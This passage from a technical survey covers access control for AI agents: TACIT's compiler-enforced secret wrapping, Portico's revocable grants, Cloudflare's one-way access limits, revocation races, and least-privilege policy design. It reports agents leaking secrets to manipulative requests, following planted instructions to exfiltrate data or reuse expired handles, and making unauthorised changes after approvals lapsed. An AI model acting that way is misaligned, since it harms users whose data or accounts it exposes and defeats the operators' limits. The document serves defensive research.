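Ordinary Scala has features that would make the compiler lose track of capabilities. For example, a cast makes the compiler treat a value as having a different type, which could list fewer capabilities. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted version of the language for agent-written code, which bans unchecked casts and similar features. Safe mode also blocks library modules unless they follow the same rules or a programmer has marked them as safe. The page's example of a marked module is a mailer that asks the user to confirm each email. Scala 3.8.3 introduced safe mode as an experimental feature, according to Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*, which cites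 the EPFL work as the model for it.

A function could also leak information by failing on purpose, since an error message can contain data. Tracking every possible error in the types would be impractical, so TACIT catches errors while the snippet runs and can wrap them like any other secret.

TACIT provides a separate, trusted model that runs locally, so an agent can have a contract summarised without being able to read it. When the agent passes wrapped text to this model, the model returns a wrapped answer. The hosted model plans the work without seeing the contract, and the local model that reads it has no tools. LACUNA also lets the local model write new code after reading the secret. The compiler applies the same rule to this new code, so the code can't send the secret anywhere either.

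The user still has to see the summary, so TACIT has two output channels. When a snippet prints a wrapped value, the channel that the hosted model reads shows only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", while a secure channel shows the user the text. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the folder capability from the earlier turn no longer exists, but the agent can compute the length from the wrapped value it kept in a variable. Again, only the user sees the number.

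Odersky and colleagues compare TACIT with CaMeL, a 2025 system that runs an agent's plan in its own Python interpreter and tracks the origin of each value. They argue that CaMeL can no longer track a value once its text enters the model's conversation, whereas TACIT never puts a secret there. CaMeL also limits the agent to a subset of Python without user-defined functions. TACIT permits most of Scala, because the compiler can check each function from its type without tracing every way the program might run.

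### What has to be trusted

TACIT treats the hosted model, the code it writes and everything it reads as potentially malicious. Its guarantees depend instead on the Scala compiler, the capability library, the software that runs the compiled code and, if the agent uses it, the local model. The existing proofs don't yet cover all of safe mode.

The check also depends on correct setup. lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's own documentation, advises users to switch off the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools because they bypass the compiler. It also says that TACIT was enforcing safe mode by searching snippets for forbidden patterns, which is weaker than having the compiler enforce it. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of later documentation, lists the compiler's own safe mode as on by default.

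Each snippet requests access to a folder, commands and hosts, so somebody else has to set the outer limits. In the later version, the operator can list permitted folders, commands and hosts. The folder limit defaults to the directory where the server started, but the host list has no default. That version also lets a snippet send a wrapped secret to a permitted host, for instance to log in to a service. If the operator hasn't listed any hosts, the only host list is the one in the agent's code, and a planted instruction could apparently add an attacker's server to it.

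The wrapper keeps secrets from getting out but doesn't protect secret files from damage. According to the later documentation, an agent can wrap any text and write it over a protected file, such as the list of keys that may log in to the computer. A setting blocks such writes, but it is off by default.

### The leak experiment

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, and added 11 openly malicious requests. Five of these requests asked for secrets directly, and six used a false story, such as an administrator who needed passwords in an emergency. Each model went through the resulting 131 trials with the secrets wrapped and again with them in plain text. A trial was free of leaks if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

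| Trials without a leak | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped, all 131 | 100% | 100% |
| Plain text, 120 injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| Plain text, 11 malicious requests | 81.8% | 27.3% |
| Plain text, all 131 | 98.5% | 91.6% |

The two models differed more than the totals show. Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 of the 11 malicious requests and MiniMax in 8. With it, leaks across both models fell from 10 in 22 to none. These requests provide most of the evidence for the wrapper, because only 3 of the 240 injections worked even without protection, too few to test it much.

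A perfect score is also expected with this design, because a model can't repeat text it never received. The attacks were meant to mislead the model, not to exploit bugs in the compiler or library.

Wrapping secrets didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with wrapped secrets and 83.3% without, and MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's gap comes partly from their setup, since it often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. These results don't show that wrapping secrets makes an agent better at ordinary tasks.

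They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo with two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another, and the benchmark counted this as a success for the attacker. In this test TACIT wrapped not only secrets but also untrusted text, such as emails and bank transactions, so the hosted model never read the planted instructions and couldn't follow them.

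The researchers describe TACIT's utility on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's, which is generous. With o4-mini, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four areas, and on office tasks it completed 52.9% against 81.4%. With Gemini, it did far better on travel tasks, at 64.3% against 1.4%, and somewhat worse on office and messaging tasks.

### The cost in finished work

Requiring a model to write Scala could make it worse at ordinary tasks. To measure this, Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They tested gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, running each task 10 times. All three models scored higher with TACIT, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gains to clearer descriptions of data and the compiler's error messages.

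On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five bugs. The researchers think coding relies more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through the library.

Compiler errors were rare. On τ²-bench, 0.32% to 7.93% of snippets needed another attempt, depending on the model and the task, and those snippets needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. For example, a dollar sign marks a variable in some kinds of Scala strings, so writing "costs $50" in one causes an error.

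The group's follow-up, LACUNA, used some newer models, with less favourable results. In LACUNA the model's code also controls the agent's loop and can call the model again, so it isn't a direct repeat of the TACIT test. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This 14-point gap is large, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the snippets the model wrote for the shop tasks.

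With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of rejected snippets ranged from 3.2% on shop tasks to 89% on telephone-company tasks. Rejecting a snippet prevents any harm it might do, but also leaves its part of the task undone. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models write worse Scala than Python because their training data contained less of it. How much this approach hinders an agent therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and on how much of the agent's behaviour has to be in code.

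### Where the guarantees stop

The types cover only Scala code, so a snippet that starts an external command such as Git is only as safe as the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping that list short and using an operating-system sandbox for anything critical.

Like the seL4 proofs, the guarantees do not cover timing channels. For example, a pure function could take longer to run when a secret begins with a particular letter.

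An accepted program can also do the wrong thing. In the banking version of TACIT, for example, the function that sends money takes the recipient as text, so an accepted program can pay a thief. When Zhao and colleagues ran AgentDojo attacks on LACUNA, 8 of 1,898 succeeded, and they note that the compiler can't stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task needs. They suggest types that also restrict values, for example by requiring a number to be below a set maximum. Until those exist, payments still need the argument checks described in the previous section.

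Finally, the approach relies on capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3. Odersky and colleagues consider Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types. According to Scala's documentation, capture checking is quite mature and should become stable soon, but its details can still change.

Odersky and colleagues argue that most of the work of adopting TACIT happens once, in response to the reasonable concern that a company would have to rebuild its tools in a language few of its engineers know. Its reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and only this part requires expertise in capture checking. Each new set of tools needs a few hundred lines describing its functions and data, about as many as the descriptions agents already use. An agent can draft these lines for a person to review.

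Compiling a snippet takes less than a second, far less than a model needs to write it. Capture checking takes up only part of that compile time. *What's in the Box* (2025), a paper by members of the same group, reports that capture checking took under 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

The reply is convincing about the amount of code, but reviewing that code matters more than the line count suggests. If a developer marks a mail tool as safe but forgets to make sending require a capability, the compiler will treat sending an email as having no outside effect. A function that handles secrets could then call the tool.

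## How long an agent should hold access

In TACIT, access to a folder ends with the block of code that requested it. Most agents don't work this way, so somebody has to decide when their access should end. It could last for a session, a task, part of a task or a single call.

How long an agent keeps access matters because it can come across a planted instruction at any point. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and, an hour later, to summarise some web pages, a line on one of those pages can trigger a payment only if the agent still has access to the bank. But if access ends too early, legitimate work stops and the agent or the user has to ask for access again.

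### What each choice gives up

| Access lasts for | Main advantage | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A session | The user approves once | A later task can use access meant for an earlier one |
| A task | Software can fix the limits before the agent reads anything hostile | Access remains after the step that needed it |
| Part of a task | Access follows the work | Something has to detect when that part is over |
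| One call | Nothing is left over to misuse | Every call needs its own decision |

An approval that stays valid for a long time can still apply after the facts that justified it have changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 advisories about now-fixed flaws in three agent products. In five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw users could approve a command that ran a script, and the approval still held after the script's contents had changed. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered, which a shorter approval period wouldn't have prevented.

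Granting access for a whole task has the advantage that the permissions are settled early. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a design in which a classifier predicts all the permissions a task needs from the task's description, so nothing the agent reads later can change the prediction. However, the prediction has to include everything the agent might need, and the agent holds all those permissions until the task ends.

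*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) argues that access should follow what the agent is doing now, "not a sandbox or session lifetime". In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create one issue on GitHub. The researchers' system, IntentCap, gives the agent a lease to create that issue, and the lease expires after its first use. AgentCap's payment tokens similarly allow one call within 30 seconds. IntentCap accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events that the researchers replayed from existing benchmarks, but they haven't yet measured how often attacks succeed against a complete agent.

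If a person has to approve every call, one-call access produces the stream of confirmations that Sharma and colleagues wanted to avoid. Google proposes letting software decide instead. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a system that judges each action on each resource, partly with AI, so that an agent's "access bubble" grows and shrinks with its needs. This is flexible, but the protection depends on the quality of thousands of separate judgements. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) suggests a simpler way to reduce approvals. Several calls often carry out a single decision by the user, so they could share one approval within explicit limits.

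### Portico: access for one part of a task

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, uses a reference monitor called Portico to apply this idea to coding agents. In his running example, an agent must add an optional timeout setting to a program. The agent starts in "src/api.py", but the setting also has to pass through "src/serialization.py", which the agent needs for only one phase of the work.

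A contract written before the task starts lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, what is forbidden and which events end a grant. The task then goes as follows:

| Step | What happens | What Portico does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The task starts | Gives the agent handles for the API file, its test file and the test command |
| 1 | The agent tries to read "notes/packaging.md" | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
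| 2 | The agent requests the serialization file | Grants the request and adds new handles to the agent's next turn |
| 3 | The agent reads and edits the file | Permits both |
| 4 | The tests pass | Closes the grant and removes its handles |
| 5 | The agent tries an old handle again | Refuses |

The request in step 2 only asks Portico to apply a rule already in the contract, so a persuasive explanation can't add the packaging notes to the list. If a rule matches, Portico creates a handle for each resource the rule covers. Each handle is valid for one task, one resource, one kind of operation and one "epoch", the period during which the grant is open. The agent can use the handles from its next turn.

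When the grant closes, Portico ends the epoch. It removes the handles from the list of actions the model sees and refuses any handle the model repeats from memory.

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes four sets of access, each contained in the one before:

available ⊇ reachable ⊇ admissible ⊇ executable

An action is available if the agent's software has a tool for it, and reachable if the computer would let that tool access the resource. It is admissible if the contract allows it now or could allow it after a request, and executable if the agent can carry it out now. Reading the packaging notes is available and reachable but never admissible. Editing the serialization file is admissible throughout the task, but executable only while the grant is open. A sandbox limits what is reachable, and a fixed list of permissions for the task limits what is admissible, but neither would stop the agent from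 editing the serialization file after step 4.

### Who can close a grant

Portico closes a grant only after an event that the agent can't trigger just by announcing it. These events include a passing test that Portico itself started, a change of phase reported by the software that organises the task, and a decision by a logged-in person. If the model writes "subgoal_complete", Portico records the text but leaves the grant open, although the same message from the organising software would close it.

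If an agent's access to a file ended only when the agent reported that it had finished, an agent that had followed a planted instruction would have no reason to report this. Its access would stay open in the cases where closing it matters most. An agent that hasn't followed such an instruction can also be wrong about whether its work is complete.

A test result isn't fully independent of the agent either. Portico runs the tests, but the agent writes the code they check, so a misled agent could keep its access to the file by leaving the tests failing. The contract in the example limits how long that access lasts by also closing the grant when the phase ends.

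### Portico against a system that never revokes

To isolate the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with an otherwise identical system that never closes them. Both gave the agent the same initial access and the same grants at the same times. In 10 runs, both completed every task and made the same decisions until Portico closed the grant. The agent then tried to reread the file. Portico rejected all 10 attempts, and the other system permitted all 10.

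In six scripted cases, the agent tried to write to a file through an old handle. Portico executed none of the forbidden writes, and the system that never revokes access executed all six. In six more cases, a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse a handle after the grant had closed. These cases covered file writes, changes to Git and network connections. Portico again executed none of the forbidden actions, and the other system executed all six.

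The results follow almost directly from the design, since the second system lacks only the ability to close a grant. They are good evidence that Portico's revocation works, but they can't measure how often an agent would try to reuse access this way in practice. Blocking the writes matters more than blocking the rereads, because an agent that has read a file usually still has its contents in the conversation, and refusing a second read protects little unless the file has changed.

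Portico's overall violation rates are harder to interpret, because the same contract determines both what Portico refuses and what the scorer counts as a violation. In a set of tests with tempting forbidden resources, agents with full access broke the contract in every run, agents in a coarse sandbox in 86% of runs and agents under Portico in none. The zero rate mainly confirms that Portico enforces its contract, and doesn't test whether the contract was right. When Santos-Grueiro changed the timeout contract so that the agent could request the packaging notes, Portico let the violation through. The tests of later reuse are more independent, because separate files that Portico never reads define the correct answers.

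He also tested whether hiding actions that the agent can't use helps, by comparing Portico with a version that enforced the same rules but showed the agent a much broader range of actions. Across 20 runs of four tasks, refused proposals rose from 67 under Portico to 84 with the broader range, though neither version executed a forbidden action. In eight other tasks, refusals fell from 48 under Portico to 39 with the broader range. These results give little evidence that showing an agent fewer options generally reduces bad proposals.

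Closing grants reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On ordinary coding tasks, Portico completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. A stricter version that allowed no requests completed only 21%, so allowing requests recovers most of the lost work. In supplementary tests on real software projects, Portico succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and setup, while a system that never revokes access succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed access too early or gave no trusted way to reopen it, and to models that didn't request access again.

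### Cloudflare: access that can only shrink

*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock that Cloudflare published in August 2026, gives each task its own credential. The credential records which agent is acting, for whom and on what task, and it expires when the task ends, if not before. Every use of it also requires a secret key, which the software around the agent holds and never passes to the model. An attacker who steals only the credential therefore can't use it.

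Before the agent starts, the system calculates a ceiling on what the task may do:

ceiling = task template ∩ user's access ∩ agent service's access

The template is an approved list of the access this kind of task needs, and it sets the upper limit on what the agent can hold. Resource owners can lower that limit, but nothing can raise it while the task is running. Reviews of past runs can change the template only for future tasks.

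During the task, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can remove access but never restore it. A policy written in advance names the events that trigger it, such as reading protected data, and the access that each event removes. If C₀ is the ceiling and C₁, C₂ and so on are the limits after each event, then:

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

The Trust Ratchet applies to everything done for the task, including work the agent has delegated, whereas Landlock's rulesets restrict a process and the programs it starts.

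### The reconciliation agent

Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's payments every night. It collects a report from the company's payment processor, compares it with two internal ledgers and posts a short summary for the finance team.

At the start, the agent receives a ceiling on its access that lasts ten minutes. Under this ceiling, the agent may fetch the processor's report, read the two ledgers, use the processor's support service and post one kind of message to the finance channel.

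The agent then asks for the report. The policy classifies the report as protected, so the software around the agent receives it but holds it back from the model. The system first removes the agent's access to the processor and its support service, leaving only the ledgers and the finance channel. Every component that enforces the limits must switch to the new ones, clear any cached decisions and confirm that it has done so. The software also cancels or finishes work that began under the old limits, and the network closes or rechecks open connections. The model sees the report only after every component has confirmed.

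The model receives the report only after every component confirms that it has switched to the new limits. If the system released the report when the tool gateway had switched but the network filter hadn't, a misled agent could open a direct connection and send the report out. A warning afterward would come too late, because an agent can copy a large amount of data in a second.

The agent next reads the ledgers, one of which contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the gateway blocks the request because the current limits don't allow access to the support service, although the original ceiling did. The network would separately block a direct connection to that service.

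The agent could still leak data through the finance channel if it could post any text there. To prevent this, a trusted program stores the result in a fixed format with a status and some totals but no free text. The agent receives an identifier for the stored result and can only ask the system to post that result.

The example also shows how restrictive the one-way rule can be. The agent needs the support service to deal with certain exceptions, but it would presumably find them by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it has lost access to the service. A new task could open the support case, but if it needs data from the report, it has to start under restrictions at least as strict as the first task's, unless an authorised process first lowers the data's classification.

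Silverlock calls the model a reference architecture and reports no tests of it. Existing standards can supply the task credentials, but not the Trust Ratchet or the coordination between components. The argument for withholding the data is sound if every route passes through the enforcement points. Silverlock expects a broad policy to refuse some harmless actions, but it is an open question how many legitimate tasks the design would block.

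### Reopening access or starting a new task

Portico ends access when the agent no longer needs it, while Cloudflare's model ends access when it becomes dangerous. Portico can restore access within the same task after a fresh trusted event, such as a new phase or a person's approval. Cloudflare's model restores access only in a newly authorised task, and even a person can't lift the restrictions on the current task.

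Each design would have trouble with the other's example. Under Cloudflare's rules, the timeout agent's ceiling would have to include the serialization file from the start, because nothing can add it later. If the system removed the file after the first tests and a later test found a bug in it, the agent would need a new task to fix one line. Under Portico's rules, a person could approve a reasonable-looking request to reopen the support service while the reconciliation agent still had the company's accounts in its context, and the agent could then send the accounts to the processor.

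The one-way rule therefore seems right for ways of sending data out, since an agent can't forget a secret it has read, but too strict for a file the agent needs to edit twice. A system could use both rules, permanently closing outside connections once the agent reads protected data and reopening files as the work requires.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how far permanent restrictions spread. They simulated teams of agents without a language model. Once an agent received sensitive data, the simulation marked that agent as sensitive for the rest of the task, along with every agent it passed information to. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or came from a marked agent, since a strict policy might block those calls. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents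 reduced the spread, as did more direct links between agents. Neither prevented it, so they conclude that such systems need a safe way to relax restrictions.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) offers two ways for an agent to continue without regaining general access. A person or a trusted program can approve one exact call, leaving every other restriction in place. Or a temporary copy of the agent can read the data and return an answer in a fixed form, such as "match" or "mismatch". The main agent never sees the data, so it keeps its access. In the reconciliation example, it could then open a support case reporting a mismatch, but it would not have the accounts to attach. A planted instruction could still make the copy return the wrong answer. Agents using APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of their benchmark tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

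### Revocation when calls run in parallel

Portico's evaluation processed one request at a time, but agents often make several calls at once. Suppose an agent sends an edit to the serialization file together with a request to run the tests. Portico checks and approves the edit. The tests then pass, and Portico closes the grant. If the edit reaches the disk a moment later, the agent has changed the file after losing access to it. Santos-Grueiro proposes either keeping such events in strict order or checking the handle again immediately before the edit takes effect.

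His study of approvals includes a similar failure with real models. Each of five models sent two changes to a support ticket in one message, and a person had approved both for version 7 of the ticket. The first change created version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second. LangChain's standard approval process made the second change anyway in all five cases. When the ticket service rechecked the approval as part of making the change, it refused the second change in all five.

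An agent can't reliably check for itself that its approval and other required conditions still hold. When one of these changed without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30 of 36. With a tool for checking the current status, the numbers fell to 2 and 22. Even a careful agent can check, get a valid answer and lose its approval before the change goes through. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports that rechecking authorisation at every sensitive operation blocked all 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated access, while a static check blocked none.

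A late check is straightforward when one service controls both the approval and the resource. If a separate service controls the resource, the approval can end while that service is making the change. Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change. But the reservation can remain valid after someone revokes the approval behind it. A longer reservation gives slow work more time to finish but also extends this leftover access.

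Tying each approval to an exact version of a record can also waste a lot of parallel work. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other fifteen approvals obsolete. When the workers changed separate records, nearly all the changes went through if the reservations lasted long enough.

Cloudflare's model avoids part of the problem by withholding protected data while the limits change. A request that the agent wrote before seeing the report can't leak it, even if the request arrives late. However, parallel work has to wait until the change is finished. The new limits apply to the whole task, so a second agent halfway through an unrelated support request would lose access too. If one component fails to respond, the data stays blocked for everyone.

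Neither design can recall work that an outside service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has placed a job in another company's queue. The queue can still run the job after the operator cancels the task, revokes the credential and sees the agent's process end. The paper's solution requires each service to set up a "fence", a point after which it rejects anything that depends on the old authorisation. In tests, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task, and when the operator withdrew the authorisation without fences. With fences, the service rejected the action. If a service can't prove that it has stopped, the system reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success.

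A lost reply causes similar uncertainty. Suppose an agent orders one laptop, the shop's reply never arrives, and the user then revokes the agent's access. Revoking access stops the agent from trying again but doesn't show whether the first order went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend counting the laptop as possibly bought until the shop confirms what happened, so that another agent on the same task doesn't order a second one.

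## Setting limits for an agent whose behaviour varies

Portico's contracts and Cloudflare's task templates both list in advance what a task may need. Such a list is fairly easy to write for an ordinary program that opens the same files whenever it gets the same input. But agents are non-deterministic, so one given the same task twice may read different files, call different tools or pass different arguments.

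### Why two runs differ

Most of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

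Even when a model always picks the most likely token, its output can vary, because computers round numbers as they add them and (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when a model processes several requests in a batch, the order of the additions depends on the batch, so other people's requests can change the last digits of the probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one ranks first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs also differed with the type and number of graphics processors. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the differences, but 32-bit numbers take up twice the memory.

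One changed token can alter an agent's next action, and so everything it reads afterwards. Tool results also change between runs, for example when a website is updated or a server responds too slowly. Finally, the provider may update the model or route some requests to another one. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, whose safety classifiers sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 29.9% of the total.

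### How much they differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had coding agents try to fix the same 500 software bugs ten times in each of twelve setups. Within a setup, the best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of bugs fixed, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the spread. Results on individual bugs varied far more. One agent fixed 34.4% of the bugs on an average attempt. With five attempts at each bug, it fixed 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times.

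Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had agents with only three tools answer 200 questions ten times each, and counted the different sequences of actions they took. Over ten runs of a question, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different sequences, and those using Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2.

Knowing which parts of a tool call vary helps in setting limits. Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models for *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, using simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same request. On a scale where 1 means that all runs were identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments scored 0.69. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because a step where two runs used different tools also counts as a complete mismatch in arguments. Arguments scored only 0.52 on vague requests, such as one to help prepare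 for tomorrow's meetings.

A developer can therefore learn which tools an agent needs more easily than which values it will pass to them. Much of the variation in arguments was harmless, such as different wording in a search, and it didn't predict whether the agent succeeded. But a monitor that compares exact values could refuse a harmless variant.

Some agents are much more predictable. In *ContractBench* (2026), which used temperature zero and a simulated clock, 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result on every run. Most of the remaining variation came from a few tasks with tight timing. But results can still vary with newer models. Davidovich and colleagues ran one programming task 100 times with GPT-5.6 Luna and no security restrictions, and 90 runs succeeded.

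### The chance of a forbidden proposal

Variation doesn't weaken a limit that software outside the model enforces. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of proposing a forbidden payment on each call, and the calls are independent. The chance of at least one such proposal in 1,000 calls is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The agent is more likely than not to propose the payment. But if every call passes through a monitor whose policy forbids the payment, it never goes through. The monitor's decision depends only on the call and the policy, so it is the same however likely the model is to propose the call.

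A filter that only usually works is much weaker. Suppose a second model reviews each call and catches 99% of forbidden payments. On average, one forbidden payment would then get through in every 100,000 calls, and the chance of at least one getting through in that many calls is again 63%. Real calls aren't independent, since an agent that has read a planted instruction may propose the same payment repeatedly. This could make the filter fail much sooner, but it doesn't affect the monitor.

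### Needs that recorded runs miss

The monitor can only enforce the policy it has, and variation makes a good policy hard to find. One approach is to record what an agent uses over a number of runs and allow only that. Suppose the agent needs a certain archive of old invoices in 2% of runs. The chance that the archive appears in none of 50 independent runs is:

(1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The policy thus has a 36% chance of leaving out the archive, in which case about one run in fifty will be refused access to it. The developer would have to record 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the archive used at least once.

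Several rare needs make this much worse. If there are ten such resources, each needed independently in 2% of runs, about 18% of runs will need at least one of them. The chance that all ten appear across 50 recorded runs is only about 1%.

*Granite* (2025) describes a system that limits the permissions of GitHub Actions, automated jobs for building and testing software, and has the same weakness. Its designers reduced the risk by identifying every event and condition in each job and triggering them by hand. They could do this because a job's branches are written in a file, but nobody has such a list for an agent. When Granite's policy misses a permission, the system refuses the request and logs it, so a developer can add the permission later. As with AgentBound's generated manifests, excess access is harder to notice, because any misuse during recording becomes part of the proposed policy.

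Leaving out anything that appears only once or twice would exclude many accidents, but it would also exclude the invoice archive. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) connects this to the "rare item problem" in data mining, where no single frequency threshold works for both common and rare patterns.

Another approach is to remove a permission and see whether the task still works. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to detect malicious instruction files in software projects. For example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the project's instruction file also tells it to upload an archive to another computer. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the destination. Aletheia runs the task with all three permissions, then again with each one removed in turn. If the program still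 passes its tests, the task didn't need the missing permission, and Aletheia flags the file. It flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

Checking whether an agent can complete its task without each permission is a good way to find suspicious requests, but removing every permission that fails the test can leave the agent without ones it needs. Suppose an agent can download a library from either of two sites. It succeeds when either site is blocked, so the test marks both permissions as unnecessary, but the task fails when both are blocked. An agent that succeeds without a permission on one run may also take a route that needs it on the next.

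### When least privilege has no single answer

In the example of the two download sites, access to either one is enough and neither includes the other, so least privilege doesn't determine which site to allow. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measured how often this happens in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to services such as Teams and company directories, has 919 named permissions. Google's tables cover 23,852 operations in 517 APIs.

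Let M(s) be the set of operations that a permission s allows. A set of permissions F then allows:

A(F) = the union of M(s) for every s in F

If T is the set of operations a task needs, F is sufficient when T ⊆ A(F). It is minimal when no other sufficient set allows only part of what F allows. Two minimal sets F and G are incomparable when each allows an operation the other does not.

Xu built tasks from related operations in the tables. A typical Google task consisted of all the operations for one type of resource. A program then found every minimal set of permissions for each task.

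| Tasks built from | Number of tasks | Share with no single minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, on behalf of a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, for an application acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, on behalf of a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, by type of resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

For example, an agent can read project information in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two permissions. The "bigquery" permission allows 286 operations, and 144 of them change something. The "cloud-platform.read-only" permission allows 565 operations across many more services, and 61 of them change something by Xu's count. The second is probably better for a company that mainly fears damage to its data, though a company that mainly fears leaks may prefer the first.

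Microsoft rates nearly every permission from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't help in choosing between two permissions. In the two larger groups of Microsoft tasks, 67.4% and 74.4% of incomparable pairs had equal ratings. In one pair, both permissions were rated 4, although one gave access to 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and the other to 11.

If an agent requests its own permissions, its access can also vary between runs, even when it follows least privilege each time. Xu showed six frontier models the names of minimal permission sets, none of which contained another, and asked each model to pick one. All six agreed in 39.8% of cases. In a separate test with five attempts at each choice, a model picked the same set every time in 73.7% of cases.

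Xu's tasks came from the published tables, not from records of agents at work, so the rates describe the tables. The large difference between Microsoft and Google suggests that much depends on how a company divides its permissions. Xu points out that a vendor could add a permission that covers only what two competing ones have in common. A gateway could do something similar by holding the broad permission itself and giving the agent a handle for only the operations in the task.

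That would solve the problem when the list of operations is fixed, but not when an agent can complete the task in several ways that need different operations, as with the two download sites. Someone then has to either allow every route, which grants more access than any single run needs, or allow only one and accept that some runs will begin with a refusal.

### Resources that did not exist when the task began

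A policy can't name a file that the agent hasn't yet created, but a handle to a folder can cover whatever the agent later puts there. A rented server or a new account is harder to limit, since it may have powers of its own. Amazon's cloud service therefore requires one permission to launch a server and another to attach a particular role to it.

The quarantine that Zhu and Wang propose for a rented computer's login also covers accounts, online services and other agents. If the provider's records leave out part of what a new resource can do, the software must assume the widest access the records allow, or refuse the resource. Before releasing a resource, the software also checks everything the task already holds, so that a policy can forbid combinations. For example, a policy could let an agent hold a resource that reads sensitive data or one that publishes to the web, but not both.

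A spending limit can't replace this check. In one of Zhu and Wang's cases, a policy allows one helper agent, but the main agent signs up for four free ones under different names. The helpers cost nothing, so a budget check wouldn't stop this. Their design traces the four names to the same controller and counts them together. In another case, a purchase is refunded, but the login that came with it may still work. The design therefore treats the login as active until the access has ended.

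The policy suits an agent whose behaviour varies because it describes what a new resource may do instead of naming the resource. The agent could rent from one provider today and another tomorrow, provided the software can interpret both providers' records. But the records must be authentic and complete enough to set a safe upper limit on the resource's powers. Zhu and Wang compared their requirements with 32 items from five existing sources and found that none supplied everything activation needs.

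### What agents do after a refusal

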